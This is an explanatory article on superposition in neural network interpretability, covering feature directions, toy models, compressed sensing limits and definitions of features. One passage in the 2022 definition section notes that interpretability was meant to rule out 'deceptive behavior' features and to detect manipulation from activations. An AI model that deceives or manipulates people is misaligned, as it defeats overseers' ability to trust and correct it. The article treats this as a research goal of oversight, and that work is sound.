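# What counts as solving superposition in neural network interpretability

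## Features, directions and superposition

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property or variable that the network is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a dog in this picture", though researchers disagree about the exact definition. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by breaking it into components that people can understand. If superposition is common, individual neurons, the obvious components to study, are probably the wrong ones. Researchers therefore talk about "solving" superposition, by which they have often meant being able to list every feature a model has, a goal that assumes a particular account of how networks represent information.

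### Features as directions

A network processes its input in layers. At each layer it produces a list of numbers, its activations, and a list of m numbers is a vector in m-dimensional space. The usual picture of what this vector contains is additive. Each feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a feature direction wᵢ, which is a fixed vector in activation space. The activation vector h is then the sum

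h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where d is the number of features. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real activations approximately have this form for properties that people would recognise in the input. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input, and only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words in a language model), where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also a reason to expect it, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give: a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature has a direction.

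To read feature i back out of h, the simplest method is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ. This gives

wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, the error from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. There is no interference if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but m dimensions have room for only m such directions. With more than m features, some directions have to overlap.

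The overlap is tolerable for two reasons. First, the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, so each overlap can be small. Second, many features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs. For example, hardly any words in a text refer to any given famous person. An absent feature has value zero, so it causes no interference.

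Superposition depends on sparsity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first feature is active, with positive value t, the dot products of h with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into t, 0 and 0, so the plane can represent three features without error when only one is active. But if all three are active with the same value, the directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

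Shi and colleagues take their definition of superposition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). A set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The second condition excludes directions that overlap but carry no recoverable information. The definition also covers a few overlapping features in a layer with dimensions to spare, but the word usually refers to the more interesting case, where the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions.

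### Polysemantic neurons

People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing. Superposition concerns feature directions, whereas polysemanticity concerns the coordinate axes (the individual neurons), and one can occur without the other.

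Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature has its own neuron: w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, the first neuron's activation becomes (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features and look polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers both of them. Shi and colleagues point out that this layer fails the first clause of the definition, even though its neurons look mixed.

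There is reason to expect features to line up with neurons only in some layers. The residual stream of a transformer (the running total to which each layer adds its output) has no special axes. One could apply any invertible linear map to it, undo the map in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with different coordinates. Other layers have what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. In these layers, a nonlinearity such as a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes features more likely to align with individual coordinates. Elhage and colleagues use the term "neuron" only for layers of this kind.

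Even with a privileged basis, neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than a shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues describe work on small networks with at least as many neurons as features, where random initialisation put several features on the same neuron and training left them there. However, a layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, because the features cannot each have their own.

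### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition is simple enough to work out by hand, and Shi and colleagues do so. Let f₁ and f₂ be independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. The layer has a single dimension, and the two features get opposite directions, +1 and −1, so that

h = f₁ − f₂

The first decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The second is the best linear readout, the straight-line function of h that predicts f₁ with the smallest average squared error. For p = 0.01, that function is 0.01 + h/2. The decoders give the following outputs for the four possible inputs.

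| Features present | Probability | h | ReLU reading of f₁ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9801 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| f₁ only | 0.0099 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| f₂ only | 0.0099 | −1 | 0 | −0.49 |
| both | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU reading is wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel. Its average squared error is therefore p². The usual way to score a readout is R², which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the feature, so that 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), which gives

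R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.01 this is 1 − 0.0101, or about 0.99.

For the linear readout, R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so R² is exactly 1/2 for any p, and making the features rarer does not help. The table shows that this is because a linear readout cannot cut off the negative value when only f₂ is present. To keep that error down, it has to underestimate f₁ when f₁ is present. At p = 0.01, the linear readout's average squared error is about fifty times that of the ReLU.

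The advantage depends on p being small, because the two features occur together more often as p grows. At p = 1/3 the ReLU readout also scores 1/2, and at p = 1/2 it scores zero. Researchers often test whether a network represents a property by fitting a linear readout, called a probe, to its activations. When p is small, a linear probe would get a mediocre score on a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly, so a low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

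### The 2022 toy model

The example shows that superposition is possible, but somebody chose those directions by hand. Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, asked in 2022 whether training would produce the same kind of arrangement without help. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they made up artificial ones. Each input x is a list of n features. Feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

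h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input) is "tied", which means that the same matrix does both the compressing and the reading out. The vector b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen. A network without the ReLU does the same at any sparsity. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network stored more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in opposite pairs like the f₁ − f₂ example, and at high sparsity every feature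 shared dimensions. As sparsity increased, a smaller version with five features and two dimensions went from storing two features at right angles, to four in two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, to all five in a pentagon at 90%.

The loss explains most of this. Without a ReLU it behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

where the first sum falls when the network represents a feature and the second rises with every overlap. For the linear network that trade is never worth making beyond m features. Adding a ReLU changes the second sum. When inputs are very sparse, most of those with anything in them have a single active feature, and for these a negative overlap costs nothing because the ReLU removes it. A negative offset b can remove small positive overlaps too, at the price of shrinking the real signals a little.

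The authors then studied how this change happens. With two features and one dimension, they varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, and trained ten networks at each setting. The second feature was either not represented, shared the dimension with the first, or had it to itself, with sharp borders between these outcomes. They call this a phase change, and partly derived it by comparing the losses of the three obvious solutions, W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. These losses cross as sparsity and importance vary, so the best solution switches abruptly. Shi and colleagues add that this calculation compares only hand-picked candidates. A comment published with the original paper reports another regime in a version without the offset, where two important and not very sparse features both get weights near 1/√2 and the network fails to distinguish them.

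The toy model's features were independent of one another and, in most experiments, equally sparse. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text, using the presence or absence of each of 10,000 common words as the features. Words are correlated, and interference between correlated features can help. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the autoencoder reconstruct the other. When the autoencoder had few dimensions or a penalty on large weights, words with related meanings formed clusters and the months of the year formed a circle. The toy model's pentagons and opposite pairs are therefore weak evidence about what to expect in a language model.

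The 2022 result still stands as an existence proof that training produces superposition in a network whose features are known by construction. Because those features are known, Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" of that model and not just a convenient interpretation. They also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Reading a network neuron by neuron

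If a layer in a real network represents more features than it has neurons, many of its neurons will each respond to a mixture of inputs, and any one feature may be spread over many neurons. Careful labelling does not fix this, since a complete set of labels for the m neurons would still not be a list of the features. The mixtures may not even be informative. Cammarata explains this worry in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*: a network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so which features share a neuron reveals almost nothing. On this view, one has to find the feature directions first and study those.

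Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects this reasoning. In an October 2026 essay that he labels a working hypothesis, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1. He interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V-shapes. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron) have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*).

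Other work supports the essay's view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the learned features meant to replace them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

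These results weaken the inference from "neurons look polysemantic" to "the network uses superposition", which the rotated example already showed to be unsafe. They are much weaker evidence against superposition itself. A large language model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions those neurons write in must overlap there even if every neuron has one clear meaning. Nanda also objects, in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might play a quite different role when it fires together with another neuron.

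## The 2022 definition: listing every feature and unfolding activations

Elhage and colleagues aimed to list a network's features rather than label its neurons. They defined a "solution to superposition" as "any method that gives us the ability to enumerate over features" or, equivalently in their view, to unfold activations. Enumerating the features means identifying every one, so that one can make statements about all of them. Unfolding means converting an activation vector of m numbers into a longer, mostly zero vector of d numbers, one for each feature. Elhage and colleagues thought of the longer vector as the activations of a larger, imaginary network that has a neuron for every feature and no interference. They hypothesized that the real network is a noisy, compressed version of that larger one.

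Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature because they hoped to rule out dangerous behaviour. In a footnote, they explain that they hoped to show, for example, that no "deceptive behavior" feature takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). Such a claim requires a complete list of features. They did not expect to show that a model has no such feature at all, since a model that represents the world will probably represent deception too.

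### What the definition promised and allowed

Elhage and colleagues also wrote that solving superposition is "equivalent to (or necessary for)" several other goals. One is to break activation space into parts that people can understand separately, much as a programmer divides a computer's memory into variables. Another is to describe a single activation in terms of pure features, such as describing a vision model's response to a dog's head as a floppy ear, short golden fur and a snout. They also wanted to interpret weights, because a weight between two neurons means little if neither neuron has a clear meaning. Solving superposition would also make simple methods safer. For example, one might look for manipulation by checking whether a new activation points in a similar direction to activations from known examples of deception. Superposition makes this check unreliable because unrelated features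 can have overlapping directions.

"Equivalent to" and "necessary for" are different claims, and the paper doesn't say which applies to which goal. Describing an activation in terms of pure features is the same as unfolding it. Interpreting weights requires both a list of features and an understanding of how the features in one layer affect those in the next.

The definition sets a standard for the result and leaves the method open. The authors saw three routes to it:

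- **No superposition.** Train a model that has none, for example by penalising large hidden activations. They expected this to be feasible but to cost a lot of performance.
- **An overcomplete basis found afterwards.** Leave the model alone and search its activations for a dictionary, a set of feature directions that outnumber the dimensions.
- **A hybrid.** Change the model so that it has less superposition, or so that its directions are easier to find, and then search for the dictionary.

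"Toy Models of Superposition" argues for the hybrid approach as follows. If training has settled on the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, the slope of the loss at that point is zero, so a small reduction in superposition should barely increase the loss.

Searching for features after training does not harm the model, but "Toy Models of Superposition" predicts that it will be harder in other ways. In a model with a privileged basis and no superposition, each feature has its own neuron, so you know from the number of neurons how many features to look for. With an overcomplete dictionary, you don't know this number, and the entries are "virtual neurons" that correspond to no visible part of the network. The problem is also huge. For a large language model, the paper describes having to factor a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens (the word fragments that the model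 processes) into a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer.

Nor can one find the directions one at a time. Without superposition, a researcher could find an interpretable direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next in what remains, as in the Gram–Schmidt process from linear algebra. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition breaks this procedure. Take the earlier example of three directions in a plane:

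w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Removing w₁ deletes the first coordinate, which leaves the other two features pointing in opposite directions along a line. Removing either of those deletes the line, which also deletes the last feature before anyone has looked for it.

### From a list of directions to feature values

*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that enumeration and unfolding are equivalent. If a network has a privileged basis and no superposition, its neurons are its features, so listing the neurons lists the features. An unfolded model is such a network, so unfolding gives the list. For the other direction, the paper appeals to compressed sensing, a field of mathematics about recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. It says that, given the feature directions, compressed sensing can be used to unfold the activations "with high probability".

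Recovering the values f from h = Wf means solving m equations for d unknowns. When d is greater than m, there are infinitely many solutions, and only sparsity can single out the right one. If any 2k of the feature directions are linearly independent, sparsity is enough to recover every f with at most k active features. Two different vectors this sparse can't produce the same h, because their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and W would map it to zero, contradicting linear independence.

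With three directions in a plane, h determines the feature values if none are negative and at most two features are active. Because w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, adding the same constant to all three values leaves h unchanged, and this is the only ambiguity. When at most two features are active, the smallest value must be zero, which fixes the constant.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, assigning red, green and blue to the three directions. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), because the two differ by 2/3 in every entry. If at most two primaries may be present, salmon is excluded because it uses all three, so the point can only represent dark red.

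But a decoder can fail even when h contains enough information. The table compares the ReLU readout with another simple decoder, which subtracts the smallest of the three dot products from each of them and multiplies the results by 2/3.

| True values | Dot products of h with w₁, w₂, w₃ | ReLU readout | Subtract the smallest, times 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
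| (1, 0.4, 0) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | (0.8, 0, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the second row, the ReLU readout misses an active feature altogether, although h determines its value. In the last row, no decoder could recover the features from h. If features could be negative, no decoder could always recover even two active features, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same h.

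### How many dimensions each decoder needs

Basis pursuit, a general-purpose decoder from compressed sensing, chooses the list of values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce h exactly. It is a form of sparse optimisation, so it solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector. It exactly recovers every f with at most k active features if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, and m is at least some constant times k log(d/k).

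The simplest thing a neural network can do between one layer and the next is take weighted sums, and it does not normally run an optimisation there. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore separates two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation is the claim that h is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the further claim that each feature i has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is within a tolerance ε of fᵢ for every f with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1.

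Their proof that k² log d dimensions are enough (up to a constant that depends on ε) uses each feature's own direction as its probe. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, k active features together cause less than ε of interference. Random directions need about (log d)/μ² dimensions to keep every overlap to at most μ. Substituting ε/k for μ gives k²(log d)/ε².

It is harder to show that no other choice of directions and probes does much better. Garg and colleagues do this by combining a theorem about matrices close to the identity with a theorem from graph theory. If there are too few dimensions, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together pushes the error past ε. The number of dimensions therefore has a lower bound of about (k²/log k) log(d/k).

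Here are the three formulas for a million features, with natural logarithms, ignoring all constants and the dependence on ε.

| Decoder | Dimensions, up to constants | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation (enough) | k log(d/k) | 115 | 921 |
| One linear map (lower bound) | (k²/log k) log(d/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| One linear map (enough) | k² log d | 1,382 | 138,155 |

The numbers only illustrate how the requirements grow, and 20,000 is not a proven minimum for k = 100. The lower bound applies only if ε is greater than √5·k^1.5/√d, which is 2.24 here, and estimates with that much error would be useless for values between −1 and 1. For k = 10 the threshold is 0.07, so the theorem applies at reasonable tolerances. Still, the gap between the decoders widens quickly as more features become active at once. An analyst with an optimiser may therefore be able to unfold an activation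 into values that the network's next layer could not read off with one linear map.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and a nonlinearity to the linear probe hardly changes their result when features are binary. In the example of two features in one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, a ReLU did far better than any linear readout because success was measured on average and the two features rarely occurred together. Garg and colleagues instead require success on every allowed combination of features.

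Ivanitskiy and colleagues study this difference. In their model, each feature is 0 or 1 and the decoder has the same form as in the toy model, ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The decoder only has to identify which features are active. For it to succeed on every combination of k active features, k can be at most of order √m, even for the most evenly spread directions. If each feature is active independently with the same small probability, the decoder succeeds with high probability when the average number of active features is well below m/log d, provided the directions have low overlap and cover the space evenly.

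One of their examples has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, and every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7, positively or negatively. Suppose k features are active. In the worst case, the interference lifts an inactive feature's reading to k/7 and lowers an active feature's reading to 1 − (k − 1)/7. A threshold can separate the two only if

k/7 < 1 − (k − 1)/7

which means k is at most 3. But the authors show a case with six active features in which a threshold of 6/7 separates active from inactive without error. The positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, as they usually will when nobody has picked the combination to cause trouble.

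For a million features of which 100 are active on average, setting m/log d = 100 gives about 1,400 dimensions, close to the figure for sparse optimisation. But with the theorem's constants and a 1% chance of failure, the guarantee requires more than 15,000 dimensions, although fewer may be enough in practice.

These results support the step from listing features to unfolding activations, but only under conditions that nobody can yet check in a language model. Shi and colleagues stress that a recovery guarantee depends on the geometry of the directions as well as on the decoder, so one has to verify the geometry before applying the guarantee to a trained network. That geometry may not meet the guarantee's conditions, because in Prieto and colleagues' word experiment the overlapping directions belonged to related words, which are the most likely to be active together. Real activations may also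 contain something besides features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) allows for this by adding a noise vector to the sum of feature directions.

### From feature values to a list

Conversely, anyone who has a vector with one coordinate for each feature can list the features. But nobody can check directly that the coordinates are the model's features. Researchers can check that the vector is sparse and that it reconstructs the activation, and a wrong dictionary can pass both tests.

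Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience with sixteen images, each showing one of four shapes in one of four colours. If a network has eight features, four for shape and four for colour, and its later layers use shape and colour separately, then its activation for a red triangle is w_red + w_triangle. A dictionary of sixteen entries, one for "red triangle", one for "red square" and so on, could also rebuild all sixteen activations exactly. This dictionary is sparser, with one active entry per image instead of two, so a method that rewards sparsity would score it higher. The value of every feature can still be recovered by adding up entries, such as the four for red shapes to get "red", but the dictionary contains none of the network's own eight feature directions.

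A successful probe doesn't necessarily identify the direction in which the network writes the feature, either. Garg and colleagues prove this with a construction that starts from nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ. Adding the same long vector to all of them gives the feature directions, and adding a different long vector, perpendicular to the first, gives the probes. The feature directions are now almost parallel to one another, and each is nearly perpendicular to its own probe. But the dot product of probe i with feature direction j is still close to that of cᵢ with cⱼ, so the readout works. This construction is ruled out if all the vectors must have length close to 1.

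Shi and colleagues review several proofs that a method recovers the true directions, each of which relies on extra assumptions. One assumes that the algorithm can choose its own inputs and observe the outputs, whereas someone fitting a dictionary usually has only a sample of activations. Another assumes that a particular statistical process generated the activations. Shi and colleagues also describe negative results, including an analysis of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a learned dictionary. In the settings it covers, the best possible solutions recover the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity.

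Some features may be too rare to appear in a sample of activations. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models can have information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. A sample of a billion tokens would contain many examples of something that occurs once in a million. But if a feature is active on one token in ten billion, and its occurrences are independent, it has about a 90% chance of being absent from that sample. A dictionary could then unfold every activation in the sample perfectly and still lack the feature.

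A feature missing from the dictionary may not become obvious even when it later occurs. Any m linearly independent directions can rebuild any activation vector if enough of them can be active, with either sign. So a dictionary might use a larger number of wrong entries to account for the missing feature, with no reconstruction error. Rare features are a problem for a standard meant to cover unexpected behaviour, because the behaviour that matters most may also be rare.

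### Levels of claim and the number of features

Shi and colleagues offer a scale that helps distinguish these claims. Each of its six levels requires different evidence.

| Level | Claim about a feature |
|---|---|
| L1, represented | Some decoder predicts the feature's value from h better than a guess that ignores h. |
| L2, accessible | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the value to within a stated error. |
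| L3, identified | A method recovers the direction wᵢ itself from samples of h, apart from its order in the list, sign and scale. |
| L4, functional substitution | Replacing h with its reconstruction preserves the model's later behaviour. |
| L5, causally used | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. |
| L6, mechanistically faithful | The explanation correctly predicts the effects of changes that nobody used to fit it. |

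A dictionary can reach one level without reaching every level before it. For example, the dictionary of sixteen coloured shapes reaches L4 on its sixteen images because it rebuilds every activation exactly, but it fails at L3.

On this scale, unfolding is an L2 claim and enumeration an L3 claim, each about every feature. The 2022 equivalence therefore means that L2 holds for all features exactly when L3 does. With known directions, L2 follows if few enough features are active and the geometry is good. Getting from L2 to L3 requires assumptions that rule out the alternative dictionaries. Enumeration also includes the claim that there are no further features, which falls outside the scale because each level concerns a given feature. The eventual goal in 2022 was to show that no deception feature takes part in a certain circuit. That claim belongs at L5 or L6, so even a perfect list would not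 establish it without more work on the circuits.

Knowing roughly how long a list of features should be would help in judging whether it is complete. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree for this purpose. For a given kind of decoder and error tolerance, it is the size of the largest set of features that is in superposition by Prieto and colleagues' definition, divided by m. A packing degree above 1 means that the layer has more readable features than dimensions. For the pair h = f₁ − f₂, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder if the features are rare enough. With a linear decoder, it is 0 at any tolerance below one half, because neither feature is readable. A layer's packing degree therefore depends on the decoder, the tolerance and the distribution of inputs.

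Compressed sensing gives a rough idea of how many features a layer could store. The common claim that a layer can store exponentially many assumes that the number active at once, k, stays fixed while the total, d, grows. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature has a fixed probability p of being active, then k grows in proportion to d. Putting k = pd into k log(d/k) gives the number of dimensions needed, m ≈ pd log(1/p), which allows about 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension. Ignoring constants again, that is around 22 when p is one in a hundred and around 1,100 when p is one in ten thousand. They saw some good news in this, since the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. But the limit rises as features become rarer, and nobody has measured how rare a language model's features are.

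The packing degree of a trained network is no easier to obtain. Shi and colleagues note that its underlying definition assumes the feature directions are known, which works for a toy model, but in a language model one has to estimate them first. The number of entries in a fitted dictionary is no substitute, because whoever fits the dictionary usually chooses that number in advance.

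## What a list of features would contain

The length of a complete list depends on what counts as one feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in 2022. They used the third but warned against settling on any definition too early.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, including both "contains a cat" and "contains a cat or a car". Elhage and colleagues thought this too broad because they wanted features to be basic abstractions that form reliably across models, and a blend of cat and car did not seem like one.

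Under a narrower definition, only properties that people can understand are features, but a network may use a property that nobody has understood yet. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, might rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has recognised. It would be odd to say that the pattern becomes a feature only once someone recognises it.

"Toy Models of Superposition" uses a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Its example is curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves and seem to appear in every sufficiently sophisticated vision model. The paper calls this definition "slightly circular". The definition also describes the features of a subject rather than those of a particular network, since a large network may have a neuron for something that a small one doesn't represent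 at all. To list the small network's features, we would also need a test of which properties it represents.

A fourth definition equates features with the network's variables. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering a model into these variables and the programs that process them. A variable need not mean anything to a person, but somebody has to decide what the variables are. In ordinary software, a programmer names them in the source code, but a network has no source code. If its next layer has ten thousand neurons, each neuron computes its own weighted sum of the activations. One could call those sums the variables, but then the list of features would again be a list of neurons.

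The four definitions can give different lists for the same network:

| Example | Any function of the input | Property people understand | Neuron in a large enough network | Variable in the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and greyhound | both, and every other grouping of dogs | both | both, if large networks reliably have both neurons | whichever of them later layers use |
| Three colours and three shapes | 512 yes-or-no properties | 6, 9 or 15 | whichever neurons large networks form | 6, if later layers use colour and shape separately |
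| Loop counter | yes | only once somebody understands the algorithm | only if large networks use the same algorithm | yes |
| Days of the week | 128 yes-or-no properties | seven days, or one "day of the week" | whichever neurons large networks form | seven or one, depending on how the network uses them |

### Dogs, coloured shapes and loop counters

Suppose every dog adds a vector d to the activation, and a greyhound adds a further vector g. The obvious list is "dog" with direction d and "greyhound" with direction g. Another list is "greyhound" with direction d + g and "any other dog" with direction d. Both have two entries and rebuild every activation exactly. The first list uses two active entries for a greyhound and the second uses one, so a method that rewards sparsity will prefer the second, which has no entry for dogs in general. (Something similar happens in real dictionaries, where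 researchers call it absorption.)

The coloured shapes from the previous section raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with three colours and three shapes. A small learned dictionary might have six latents (entries), one for each colour and each shape, and a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The gap widens quickly with more properties and values. With three properties of ten values each, the separate list has 30 entries and the combined list has 1,000.

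Sparsity favours the combined list, but testing how the network uses colour and shape may show which list is right. If later layers use colour without regard to shape, replacing the "red" part of an activation with the "blue" part should have the same effect on a circle as on a triangle. The variable definition would then give six features. The definition in terms of large networks could give a different answer, because a network with spare neurons might dedicate one to blue squares.

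Estimates of how many features a model has depend on this choice too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, discusses a dictionary with 13 million latents. It had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street corners there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places and concluded that there were probably at least two orders of magnitude more features to find. His estimate depends on each coffee shop having its own feature. If Claude represents a shop by combining features for "coffee shop", a street and a neighbourhood, it can store information about many more places without having many more features.

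Suppose a network solves a task by repeating a step and uses a loop counter to track the repetitions. The count is part of the computation, and the input determines it, but it need not correspond to anything in the text that the model reads or writes. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it, so they could examine the counter and not recognise it. A larger network might solve the task in one step and have no counter.

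### The days of the week

All these examples treat a feature as one number multiplied by one direction. Engels and colleagues asked whether some features need more than one number. In their version of the sum, the feature value fᵢ becomes a short list of numbers, and the direction wᵢ becomes a matrix Vᵢ whose columns span a small subspace:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

One can always bundle two ordinary features into a two-dimensional one, so they needed a way to exclude mere bundles. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

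- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture. On some of the inputs where it is active, b is zero and only a varies, and on the others b is not zero. Their example is "breed of dog", if each breed has its own direction.

Real data rarely satisfies either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close it comes. For independence, they take the smallest mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between a and b over all rotations. For mixtures, they take the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around any one straight line.

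To find candidate multidimensional features in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, researchers grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders into 1,000 clusters with similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on their combined score. The researchers didn't know why they found so few other interpretable clusters.

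They then tested whether models use the circles. They wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. They found the plane in which the starting days formed a circle, moved the activation to another day's position in that plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the correct one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation did. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

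In his July 2024 reply, Olah accepted that the 2022 definition of a linear representation had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He thought only the second mattered much. Linear behaviour requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. A circle representing the days of the week can meet both requirements if each day is a ray from the centre. Moving outwards along Tuesday's ray then makes the activation "more strongly Tuesday", and moving to another ray changes the day.

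This keeps the account linear but does not give a definite list of features. Each ray looks like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, but if the circle is continuous, there are infinitely many rays and nothing to single out seven of them as the days of the week. Olah suggested checking whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for one continuous feature rather than several separate ones.

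The scores that Engels and colleagues used can't settle this, because they hardly distinguish a ring from seven points. With the band width they used, the band contains at most about 22% of the points on a perfect ring, and at most 2/7, or about 29%, of seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon. The heptagon is even reducible under their exact definition, because a line through two corners makes it a mixture. But they also tried something close to Olah's test on Mistral. "Very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday.

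Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced those shifts in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that they mean little. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.
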